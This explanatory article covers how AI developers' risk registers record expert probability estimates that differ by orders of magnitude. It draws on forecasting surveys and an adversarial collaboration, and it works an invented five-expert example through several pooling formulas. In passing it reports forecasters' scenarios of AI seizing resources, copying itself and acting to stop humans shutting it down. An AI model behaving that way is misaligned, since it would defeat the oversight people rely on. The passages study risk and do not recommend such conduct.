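# Recording expert disagreement that spans orders of magnitude in AI risk registers

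## Risk registers and the probabilities in them

A risk register is a list of the hazards an organisation faces, which it keeps up to date. Each entry names a hazard and records its likelihood and severity, the mitigations in place or planned, the person responsible for it and the date of the next review. Hospitals, banks and government departments keep registers, and project managers may keep one for the length of a single project. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems keep a continuously updated register as the central record of every risk they have identified.

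The likelihood field is particularly difficult for such a company because several of the hazards on its list have never occurred, and credible experts can differ about their probability by a factor of a thousand. The entry will affect which mitigations the company funds, and it will remain as evidence of what the company believed when it made its decision.

### The fields and their readers

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a flood, a software flaw or an AI model that could help someone build a weapon. A hazard alone is usually too vague to assign a probability to. In its December 2025 guidance on cybersecurity registers, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a manager who says "I'm worried about floods". Analysts need a scenario, which is a specific chain of events from cause to harm. For example, a hurricane causes a storm surge,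 the surge floods the data centre and damages critical file servers, and the business loses revenue. Severity is the size of the harm if the scenario happens, measured in money, lives or some other unit.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorts them by cause and domain. About 5% of the risks concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A developer building a register can easily find candidate hazards there, but still has to supply the probabilities.

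NIST's template has twelve fields: an identifier, a priority, a description, a category, the likelihood, the impact (its term for severity), an exposure rating that combines those two, the type, cost and description of the response, the owner, and the status. The version that Campos and colleagues suggest for AI developers emphasizes measurement more. It includes an owner, the risk level before and after mitigation, indicators that track the hazard and the controls, how strong the controls must be at each level of the hazard indicators, and an action plan.

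Neither list has a field for a second opinion on likelihood. NIST describes a companion document, the risk detail record, which holds assumptions, considerations and the names of the people involved so that the register stays a summary. A disagreement between experts could go there, but someone who reads only the register would not see it.

Engineers read an entry to see which scenario their controls must stop and how well those controls work. Executives compare entries to divide a budget between them. Auditors check whether the company followed its own process. Regulators want to know whether that process is adequate, and in some places legal duties now apply directly to AI developers. Information can get lost between these readers. Campos and colleagues warn that each level of management has an incentive to pass good news upwards, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the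 information relevant to a risk decision. A high estimate from only one expert seems likely to be left out.

### Why the likelihood field usually holds one value

The pressure to record a single probability comes mostly from the need to calculate exposure, which NIST defines as the loss if the event occurs multiplied by the probability that it occurs. Once every entry has an exposure, staff can sort the list and combine the registers of different departments into one for the whole enterprise. NIST also asks for a consistent time frame, since a probability per year and a probability per decade do not belong in the same column.

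*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the NIST guidance, works through an example with a fictional company. The company polls its security leaders with the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The leaders put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at between 50% and 70%, with a mean of 60%. A successful attack would cost between $1.7 million and $2.4 million, most likely $2.0 million. The company enters an exposure of 0.6 × $2.0 million = $1.2 million.

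Quinn and colleagues add that organisations often record the ranges too, and that this exposure might instead have read "$1.02 million to $1.44 million". Those endpoints come from multiplying the low and high losses by the same 60%, so the range leaves out the disagreement about likelihood. If the likelihood had also varied, from 50% to 70%, the range would have run from $0.85 million to $1.68 million. The omission makes little difference here because the two likelihoods are close together, but likelihood estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand produce exposures that differ by the same factor.

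An acceptance criterion is the rule a developer uses to decide that a risk is low enough to proceed. When the rule is a numerical limit, it also encourages developers to record the risk as a single number, because that is the simplest thing to compare with the limit. Campos and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures catastrophic to an aircraft occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI has no equivalent yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the definition of acceptable risk underdeveloped across the industry, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' published frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds.

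Many registers record likelihood as a word or a code, which is still one value. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, assessors code each risk as "one severity category and one probability level" (quoted in U.S. Air Force, 2014). The choice of probability level can change the risk's rating. In the matrix that NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduces in its slides on the standard, a catastrophic hazard rates as High if it is "occasional", Serious if it is "remote" and Medium if it is "improbable".

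A single level can also cover a very wide range of probabilities. According to an NDIA history of the matrices, an earlier version of the standard, 882C, gave example bands in which "remote" ran from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. Two assessors whose estimates differed almost a thousandfold could therefore both record "remote".

A register can give more than one value for likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of where AI practice departs from established risk management, notes that existing standards allow an organisation to express a risk through several values. It also warns that numerical scores make comparison easier but can compress uncertainty and suggest more precision than anyone has. The danger is greatest when managers use the scores to compare unlike hazards or to allocate resources, which is much of what a register is for.

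### What a probability means for an event that has never happened

Two fair dice come up double six with a probability of 1 in 36, and no amount of studying the dice will improve on that figure. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. If someone may have loaded the dice, the player is also uncertain about whether they are fair, and could find out by weighing them or watching them rolled for an hour. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

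A single probability can combine chance and lack of knowledge in any proportion. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in every three-year period, purely by chance. A second hazard has a 99% chance of being impossible and a 1% chance of being possible, in which case it has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring in every period. Both have a probability of 1 in 1,000 for the next three years, so a register would show them as equal.

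However, the two hazards call for different treatment. Research will not change the probability of the purely random hazard, but it could change that of the doubtful one to zero or to 1 in 10, a hundred times the number in the register. Over 100 such periods, the random hazard is also more likely to occur at least once, with a chance of about 9.5% compared with about 1% for the doubtful one.

Large disagreement between experts is usually a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since people who know that a pair of dice is fair agree on the probability of a double six. The most familiar meaning of a probability is a frequency, the share of similar cases in which the event occurred. For some AI hazards there are no similar cases, which raises the question of what the experts are disagreeing about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives loss of control over an AI system as an example of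 a risk that is harder to measure because there is no relevant historical data.

A probability can instead express a degree of belief, which can be measured with bets. Quinn and colleagues recommend that analysts ask themselves whether they would bet $100 that the true value falls inside their stated range. A similar test works for a single event. An expert is offered a choice between two tickets. One pays a prize if the event happens within three years, and the other pays the same prize if a blind draw from 1,000 balls picks the one marked ball. An expert who has no preference between the tickets holds a probability of 1 in 1,000. The test is a little artificial for a catastrophe, because the winner may not care about a prize by then, but it shows that a probability can have meaning without any past events behind it, even though it doesn't show that the number is right.

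Analysts can often tie such beliefs to evidence by breaking the scenario into steps, some of which have happened before. In another example from Quinn and colleagues, a known hacking group has a 70% chance of targeting a hospital system and a 30% chance of succeeding if it does, which makes 21% overall. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to break down scenarios in the same way, from what a model can do to the harm in the world. The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. One badly misjudged step can make the product wrong by a large factor.

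Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that where historical data are scarce or absent, assessors should estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as one band per order of magnitude (a factor of ten). For example, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are three orders of magnitude apart.

### The five-expert case

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer's register has an entry for the risk that someone will misuse the company's model within the next three years to carry out an attack that does $10 billion of harm. The risk owner asks five credible experts to estimate the probability without any new mitigation.

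| Expert | Probability over three years | Odds | Chance that nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 99% |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 99.9% |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 99.9% |
| D | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 99.99% |
| E | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | 99.999% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, or p / (1 − p). For rare events, odds and probability are almost equal, so a probability of 0.01 corresponds to odds of about 0.0101. The difference grows as events become more likely, and a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The distinction will matter because some formulas for combining expert opinions use odds.

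The company can buy one mitigation, which removes 90% of the probability. That lowers every expert's estimate by one order of magnitude, so the ratio between A's and E's estimates stays the same. The supplier first quotes $6 million and later $15 million. The company's acceptance criterion for this hazard is a probability of no more than 1 in 2,000 over the same three years, which falls between D's estimate and those of B and C.

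Waiting for events to show who is right will not help much. All five experts expect three quiet years, and the probability A gives them is only about 1% lower than E's. It would take roughly 229 quiet three-year periods in a row, or nearly 690 years, to favour E over A by ten to one, and the technology and its users would have to stay unchanged throughout.

The risk owner still has to fill in the likelihood field. The owner could enter only the figure from the expert whose judgment the company trusts most, or a pooled figure, calculated with a formula (a pooling rule) that turns several probabilities into one. The owner could also enter a category such as "remote", which under the 882C example bands would cover D and E, with B and C exactly on its upper edge. A range would run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The entry could also hold all five estimates with each expert's reasons, but that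 would leave no single number for the exposure formula.

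## How far experts differ on AI hazards, and why

The estimates in the five-expert case differ by a factor of a thousand, and some real disagreements about AI are larger. The gap depends on who answers, how far ahead they look and which event they have in mind. Since 2022, researchers have asked several organised groups of experts for such estimates. The results can help a risk owner work out whether two experts disagree about the world or have answered different questions.

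### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in other risks, about 30 AI experts, and superforecasters (people who had predicted events unusually accurately in earlier contests). Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued written reasons.

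The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict each other's answers and score better the closer their predictions are.

The tournament's questions defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The researcher Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports each group's median forecast. The last column here shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

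| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups disagree most about the nearest date, and more about extinction than about catastrophe. This is awkward for a developer, whose register usually covers the next few years and some very extreme events.

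Individual estimates can differ by much more than group medians do. Among the outside estimates that Hadshar lists for comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, while Fodor gives it a 0.0005% chance of causing extinction by the same year. The first figure is 20,000 times the second. Some of the gap comes from Ord's broader category, which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but that difference in definition seems unlikely to explain four orders of magnitude.

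The tournament is now mainly of historical interest, because its participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, which the institute has since set up to survey experts and the general public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

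The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members again considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, this time with separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

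The assumed speed of progress therefore changes the median about twelvefold for 2030 and fivefold for the later dates. Two experts could agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still enter different numbers in a register because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. These medians don't show how much the panel's members differ within a scenario, which would require the spread of their answers.

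*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but each expert rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. When they assumed that companies and governments would continue their existing practices, they gave the catastrophic level an average of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Those two averages fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

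Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. This interval describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the range of opinion, and it would get narrower as more experts joined even if they disagreed just as much. A risk owner who recorded it in a register as the range of expert views would make the experts look far more united than they were.

The experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity. Their typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but they gave very different probabilities to a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about hazards without a historical record, such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, than about hazards with some precedent, such as cybercrime. The experts agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers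 of general-purpose AI was "highly responsible" or "primarily responsible".

The sample may over-represent people who are concerned about AI. Some experts nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. People who study a particular danger may also rate it higher than others would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the limits of expert surveys, along with framing effects and anchoring, which is people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or description they see.

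Public warnings are harder to compare with these estimates. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarised the message as a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity within a decade. That phrase fits both a probability of 1 in 5 and the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction by 2030, which was 1 in a million. Anyone entering such a warning in a register needs to know which of the two the speaker means.

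### How definitions create apparent disagreement

Side by side, the 2026 results could suggest that experts disagree enormously. The Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within about five years. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of any AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on the scenario. The first estimate is at least 21 times the second.

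However, the two panels judged different events. Killing more than 10% of the world's people means more than 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, one million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic. The catastrophic row of the study's severity scale, which MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* reproduces, also includes harms that need not kill anyone, such as a "total surveillance state". Saeri and colleagues caution that their looser definition makes their figures hard to compare with those from forecasting tournaments.

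Estimates from the institute's own panel vary widely with the threshold, even when the same people answer. In the ninth wave, members estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%. For an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by the same date, the median expert said 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. A reader who saw only the word "catastrophe" beside each figure could mistake this gap for a dispute between optimists and pessimists.

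The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did, which reverses the order of the two groups. Superforecasters were sceptical earlier about events that would kill hundreds of millions of people or more, but they evidently don't give low probabilities to every kind of AI harm.

An attack that cost $150 billion but killed nobody would be catastrophic on the Delphi scale, while the institute's panel would count it as a major harm event but not a catastrophe. The attack in the five-expert case does $10 billion of harm, the top of the Delphi study's "severe" band for financial loss. The next band begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which appeared when they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test showed that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion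 a year.

Experts can also agree on the size of an event and disagree about whether AI caused it. The median expert on the institute's panel attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Members who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who attributed a low share treated the other routes as substantial dangers in their own right. Likewise, in the five-expert case, if an attacker consults the company's model but could have managed without it, expert A might count the attack and expert E might not.

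Even careful survey designers can misdescribe their own questions. In its 2025 report on the panel, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match the "rapid" scenario. The question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the question asks for a forecast of other people's answers, which can differ from a person's own belief about AI.

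In an example adapted from titotal, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, so the expert could honestly answer 36% while believing the chance is 23%.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report and also revised its online announcement, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* confirm. It defended the design by arguing that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was. It also said that its main findings did not depend on this question. Those defences seem reasonable, but researchers cannot tell from the corrected report which question each respondent had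 in mind, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The error concerned a question about AI progress in 2025 and did not affect the risk questions of the ninth wave.

### An eight-week argument between two groups

The institute wanted to know what disagreement remains when people share a definition and have time to talk, so it organised an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that it ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants in two equal groups. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, whom the organisers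 expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of this group.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

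The participants then spent eight weeks on the problem, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read material making the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists.

| Group and time | Median | Mean | Range |
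|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Some accounts of the study give the disagreement as 0.1% against 25%, the medians from before the discussion, and others give 0.12% against 20%, the medians from after it. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, while the ratio fell from 250 to about 167, or from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2.2. A register that records likelihood in bands of one order of magnitude would hardly show this change.

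Little of that modest change came from the debate. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were beginning to react. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another sceptic changed a figure only to correct a typing error, so the thousandfold rise in the group's lowest estimate may not reflect a change of mind.

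The ranges are as informative as the medians. After the discussion, the sceptics' highest estimate was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%. The sceptics' own estimates still differed by a factor of 20,000, far more than the two groups' medians did. A risk owner who recorded only the sceptics' median of 0.12% would leave out this larger disagreement.

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how common either view is among experts. It is valuable because it ruled out one explanation for the disagreement. After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk and could not absorb them in the time available. In the new study, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, and they still disagreed by more than two orders of magnitude.

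### Where the remaining disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement was still about definitions. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, a 32-fold difference, compared with more than a hundredfold for existential catastrophe. Some sceptics evidently thought that AI might kill billions of people without causing extinction or permanent collapse, perhaps because people in remote places would be hard to reach.

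The gap almost closed when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a list of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing. This agreement is of little use in a three-year register, because the two groups expect the danger at such different times.

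Differences in evidence explain less of the disagreement than one might hope. The participants proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without developing those abilities.

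But learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps show why. A sceptic who starts at 1% considers a fairly informative question, whether a warning sign will appear, and gives it a 20% chance. If the sign appeared, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37%, an increase of only about half an order of magnitude. If it did not, the estimate would fall to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%), as they must if the sceptic is reasoning consistently.

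The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, meaning whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Those most informative to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A study that a developer pays for to settle a disagreement could therefore easily persuade only one side.

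Most of the difference seems to come from the experts' accounts of how one thing would lead to another. The two groups agreed about the first step, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median year in which the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

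Hadshar reports a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, in which participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without that assumption, the same people's medians for AI-caused extinction had been 0.225% and 2%. The assumption reduced the ratio between the two groups' medians from about nine to six, so most of the gap remained.

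In their written reasons, the doubters argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that AI would have little reason to pursue people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that AI could use many means, such as engineered pathogens or attacks on supply chains, and that it might act first to prevent people from shutting it down.

Karger and Kuusela (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of AI's effects on the economy. The variation in experts' forecasts came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. They studied economic change rather than catastrophe, but the result makes it less likely that better forecasts of AI capabilities alone would settle disputes about harm.

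Moderate differences between experts can produce very large gaps in the results of a causal model. Suppose the attack in the five-expert case requires five steps, each of which depends on the one before. If expert A gives each step a 40% chance, the result is 0.4⁵, or about 1 in 100. If expert E gives each step a 10% chance, the result is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. They differ by a factor of four on each step but about a thousand on the result. Colleagues who saw only the final figures might think one of the experts was being absurd. If they saw the estimates for each step, they would find fairly ordinary disagreements, and the company might be able to test one or two of them.

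The last source of disagreement is how far to trust such chains of reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that these arguments help to predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

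A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that the same attitude may be what mainly divides machine-learning researchers. The commenter calls the cautious researchers epistemically conservative, meaning that they resist drawing strong conclusions from abstract argument when they have little directly relevant data.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration debated whether this is a difference in temperament. One suggested that it follows from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another accepted this but thought it did not make the concerned side's case stronger, since long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The institute doesn't know whether the two groups would treat theory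 the same way on other subjects, or whether people who trust theory forecast less accurately.

The disagreement may also have social causes. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would see a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Even so, five experts from the same circle may provide fewer than five independent opinions.

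### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

A more basic objection is that nobody should base policy on these estimates, and that writing 0.12% in a register makes a guess look like a measurement. People normally trust a probability because it rests on a record of similar events, a well-tested theory or the forecaster's past accuracy. AI catastrophe has no record of similar events, and experts disagree about the theory. As for past accuracy, Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions resolved within two years. One of their participants described a forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

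The surveys partly support this objection. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% mark. That matters for a developer's acceptance criterion because Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

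It is also hard to decide whom to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say, tended to give lower estimates. The median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among all the AI experts but 0.03% among those in the top fifth. Hadshar allows that this might justify giving more weight to the lower figures, but that top fifth contained only five experts. The superforecasters also earned their better scores by predicting one another's answers, which may only show that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

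Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation from past rates on some types of question, although they were much less accurate than forecasts for the first two years. This is fairly weak support for an estimate of an unprecedented event, and weaker still for distinguishing a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

A stronger reply is that an unreliable estimate could as easily be too low as too high, so its unreliability is no reason to treat the hazard as negligible. The company in the five-expert case still has to decide whether to buy the mitigation. If it leaves the likelihood field empty, whoever decides will use an unstated probability that nobody else can examine or challenge.

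Some decisions also don't depend on the exact probability. One sceptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that policy should be the same whether the probability of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because either figure is far too high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the risk from AI differed by an order of magnitude, but Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks to humanity.

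This reply works better for governments choosing priorities than for a developer filling in a register. The company is weighing a specific mitigation at a specific price, and credible experts' estimates fall on both sides of its acceptance criterion of 1 in 2,000, so it can't avoid the disagreement by noting that everyone takes the hazard seriously.

The objection applies to false precision, especially a single figure with no stated source. It has less force against an entry that gives each expert's estimate and reasons, because readers can then see how much rests on judgment. Some of that judgment can be tested soon, since most of the collaboration's short-term questions resolve by 2030, when researchers will be able to compare how accurate the two groups were. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accuracy on those questions should raise confidence in the same people's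 estimates for 2100.

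## Combining different estimates into one number

A pooling rule gives a risk owner a single probability for the exposure formula. Researchers have studied these rules since at least the 1960s and have proved that no rule has all the properties a risk owner might reasonably want. When estimates are as far apart as those in the five-expert case, the choice of rule can change the answer by a factor of 300.

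### The formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. If p₁ is the first expert's probability and w₁ is that expert's weight, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Weights can reflect how well each expert has done on test questions, but the calculations here give all five experts a weight of one-fifth. Their estimates add up to 0.01211, so the linear pool is about 0.0024. Expert A's estimate of 0.01 makes up 83% of that total.

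The logarithmic pool multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities. If o₁ stands for the first expert's odds, the pooled odds O and the pooled probability P are

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

P = O / (1 + O)

With equal weights, O is the geometric mean of the five experts' odds, or the fifth root of their product. The calculation is easier to follow in base-10 logarithms. The logarithms of the odds are about −2, −3, −3, −4 and −5, which average −3.4, so O is about 10^−3.4, or 0.0004. If a hazard has more than two possible outcomes, the analyst takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1.

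The median is the middle estimate, 0.001. Extremising multiplies the log-odds of an already pooled estimate by a factor above one. With a factor of 1.5, log-odds of −3.4 become −5.1, a probability of about 0.000008. This is lower than any of the five experts' estimates.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0024 | 1 in 400 |
| Median | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 |
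| Logarithmic pool, extremised by 1.5 | 0.000008 | 1 in 125,000 |

The first two results exceed the company's acceptance criterion of 1 in 2,000 and the last two meet it.

### The effect of one extreme estimate

The rules respond very differently when one expert moves further from the others.

| Change to the estimates | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
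| A rises to 1 in 10 | 0.0204 | 0.001 | 0.00064 |
| E falls to 1 in 10 million | 0.0024 | 0.001 | 0.00016 |
| E falls to zero | 0.0024 | 0.001 | 0 |

The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimate and barely changes with how low the others are. It can never fall below one-fifth of A's figure, whatever the other four experts believe. The logarithmic pool responds to ratios, so cutting E's estimate a hundredfold divides the pool by the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5. The median is the same in every row because outliers don't affect it, but this also means that it would be 0.001 even if A were certain of an attack.

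If one expert says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero even if the other four each say 90%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. If one expert says zero and another says 100%, the formula is undefined. Some forecasters argue that anyone who gives exactly zero is not taking the question seriously, so the analyst can ignore them. Others replace the most extreme answers with a less extreme limit.

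That limit affects the result. If E says zero, the pool is about 0.00025 when the analyst substitutes 1 in a million, and about 0.00006 when the analyst substitutes 1 in a billion. A substitute that works for more likely events can be useless for a rare one. Replacing zero with 1%, for example, would make E, the most sceptical of the five experts, appear as worried as A.

Experts who know the formula could also exploit it. If E wants the company to release its model and reports 1 in a billion, the logarithmic pool falls by more than a factor of six. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that, under its definition of manipulation, no logarithmic pool that treats all experts alike can rule out this kind of misreporting. The linear pool is easier to push upwards, since A could raise it to about 10% by reporting 1 in 2. An expert whose estimate is already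 above or below the median cannot move the median by exaggerating further in the same direction.

### What each rule preserves

The first desirable property is marginalisation, which means that the pooled probability of a whole agrees with the pooled probabilities of its parts. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give an example with two weather forecasters. One gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses those figures. A logarithmic pool over the three outcomes puts the chance of no rain at 51.5%, although both forecasters put it at 50%.

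The discrepancy can be much larger for rare hazards. Suppose two experts assess the risk of attacks on a power grid and a payment system, assuming that at most one attack will happen. One gives them probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the other reverses the figures. Both put the total risk at 1.01%. If the register has one row for both attacks, the logarithmic pool is also 1.01%. If it has two rows and the analyst pools over all the outcomes, each attack gets about 0.1% and the total is only 0.2%. The linear pool gives 1.01% either way.

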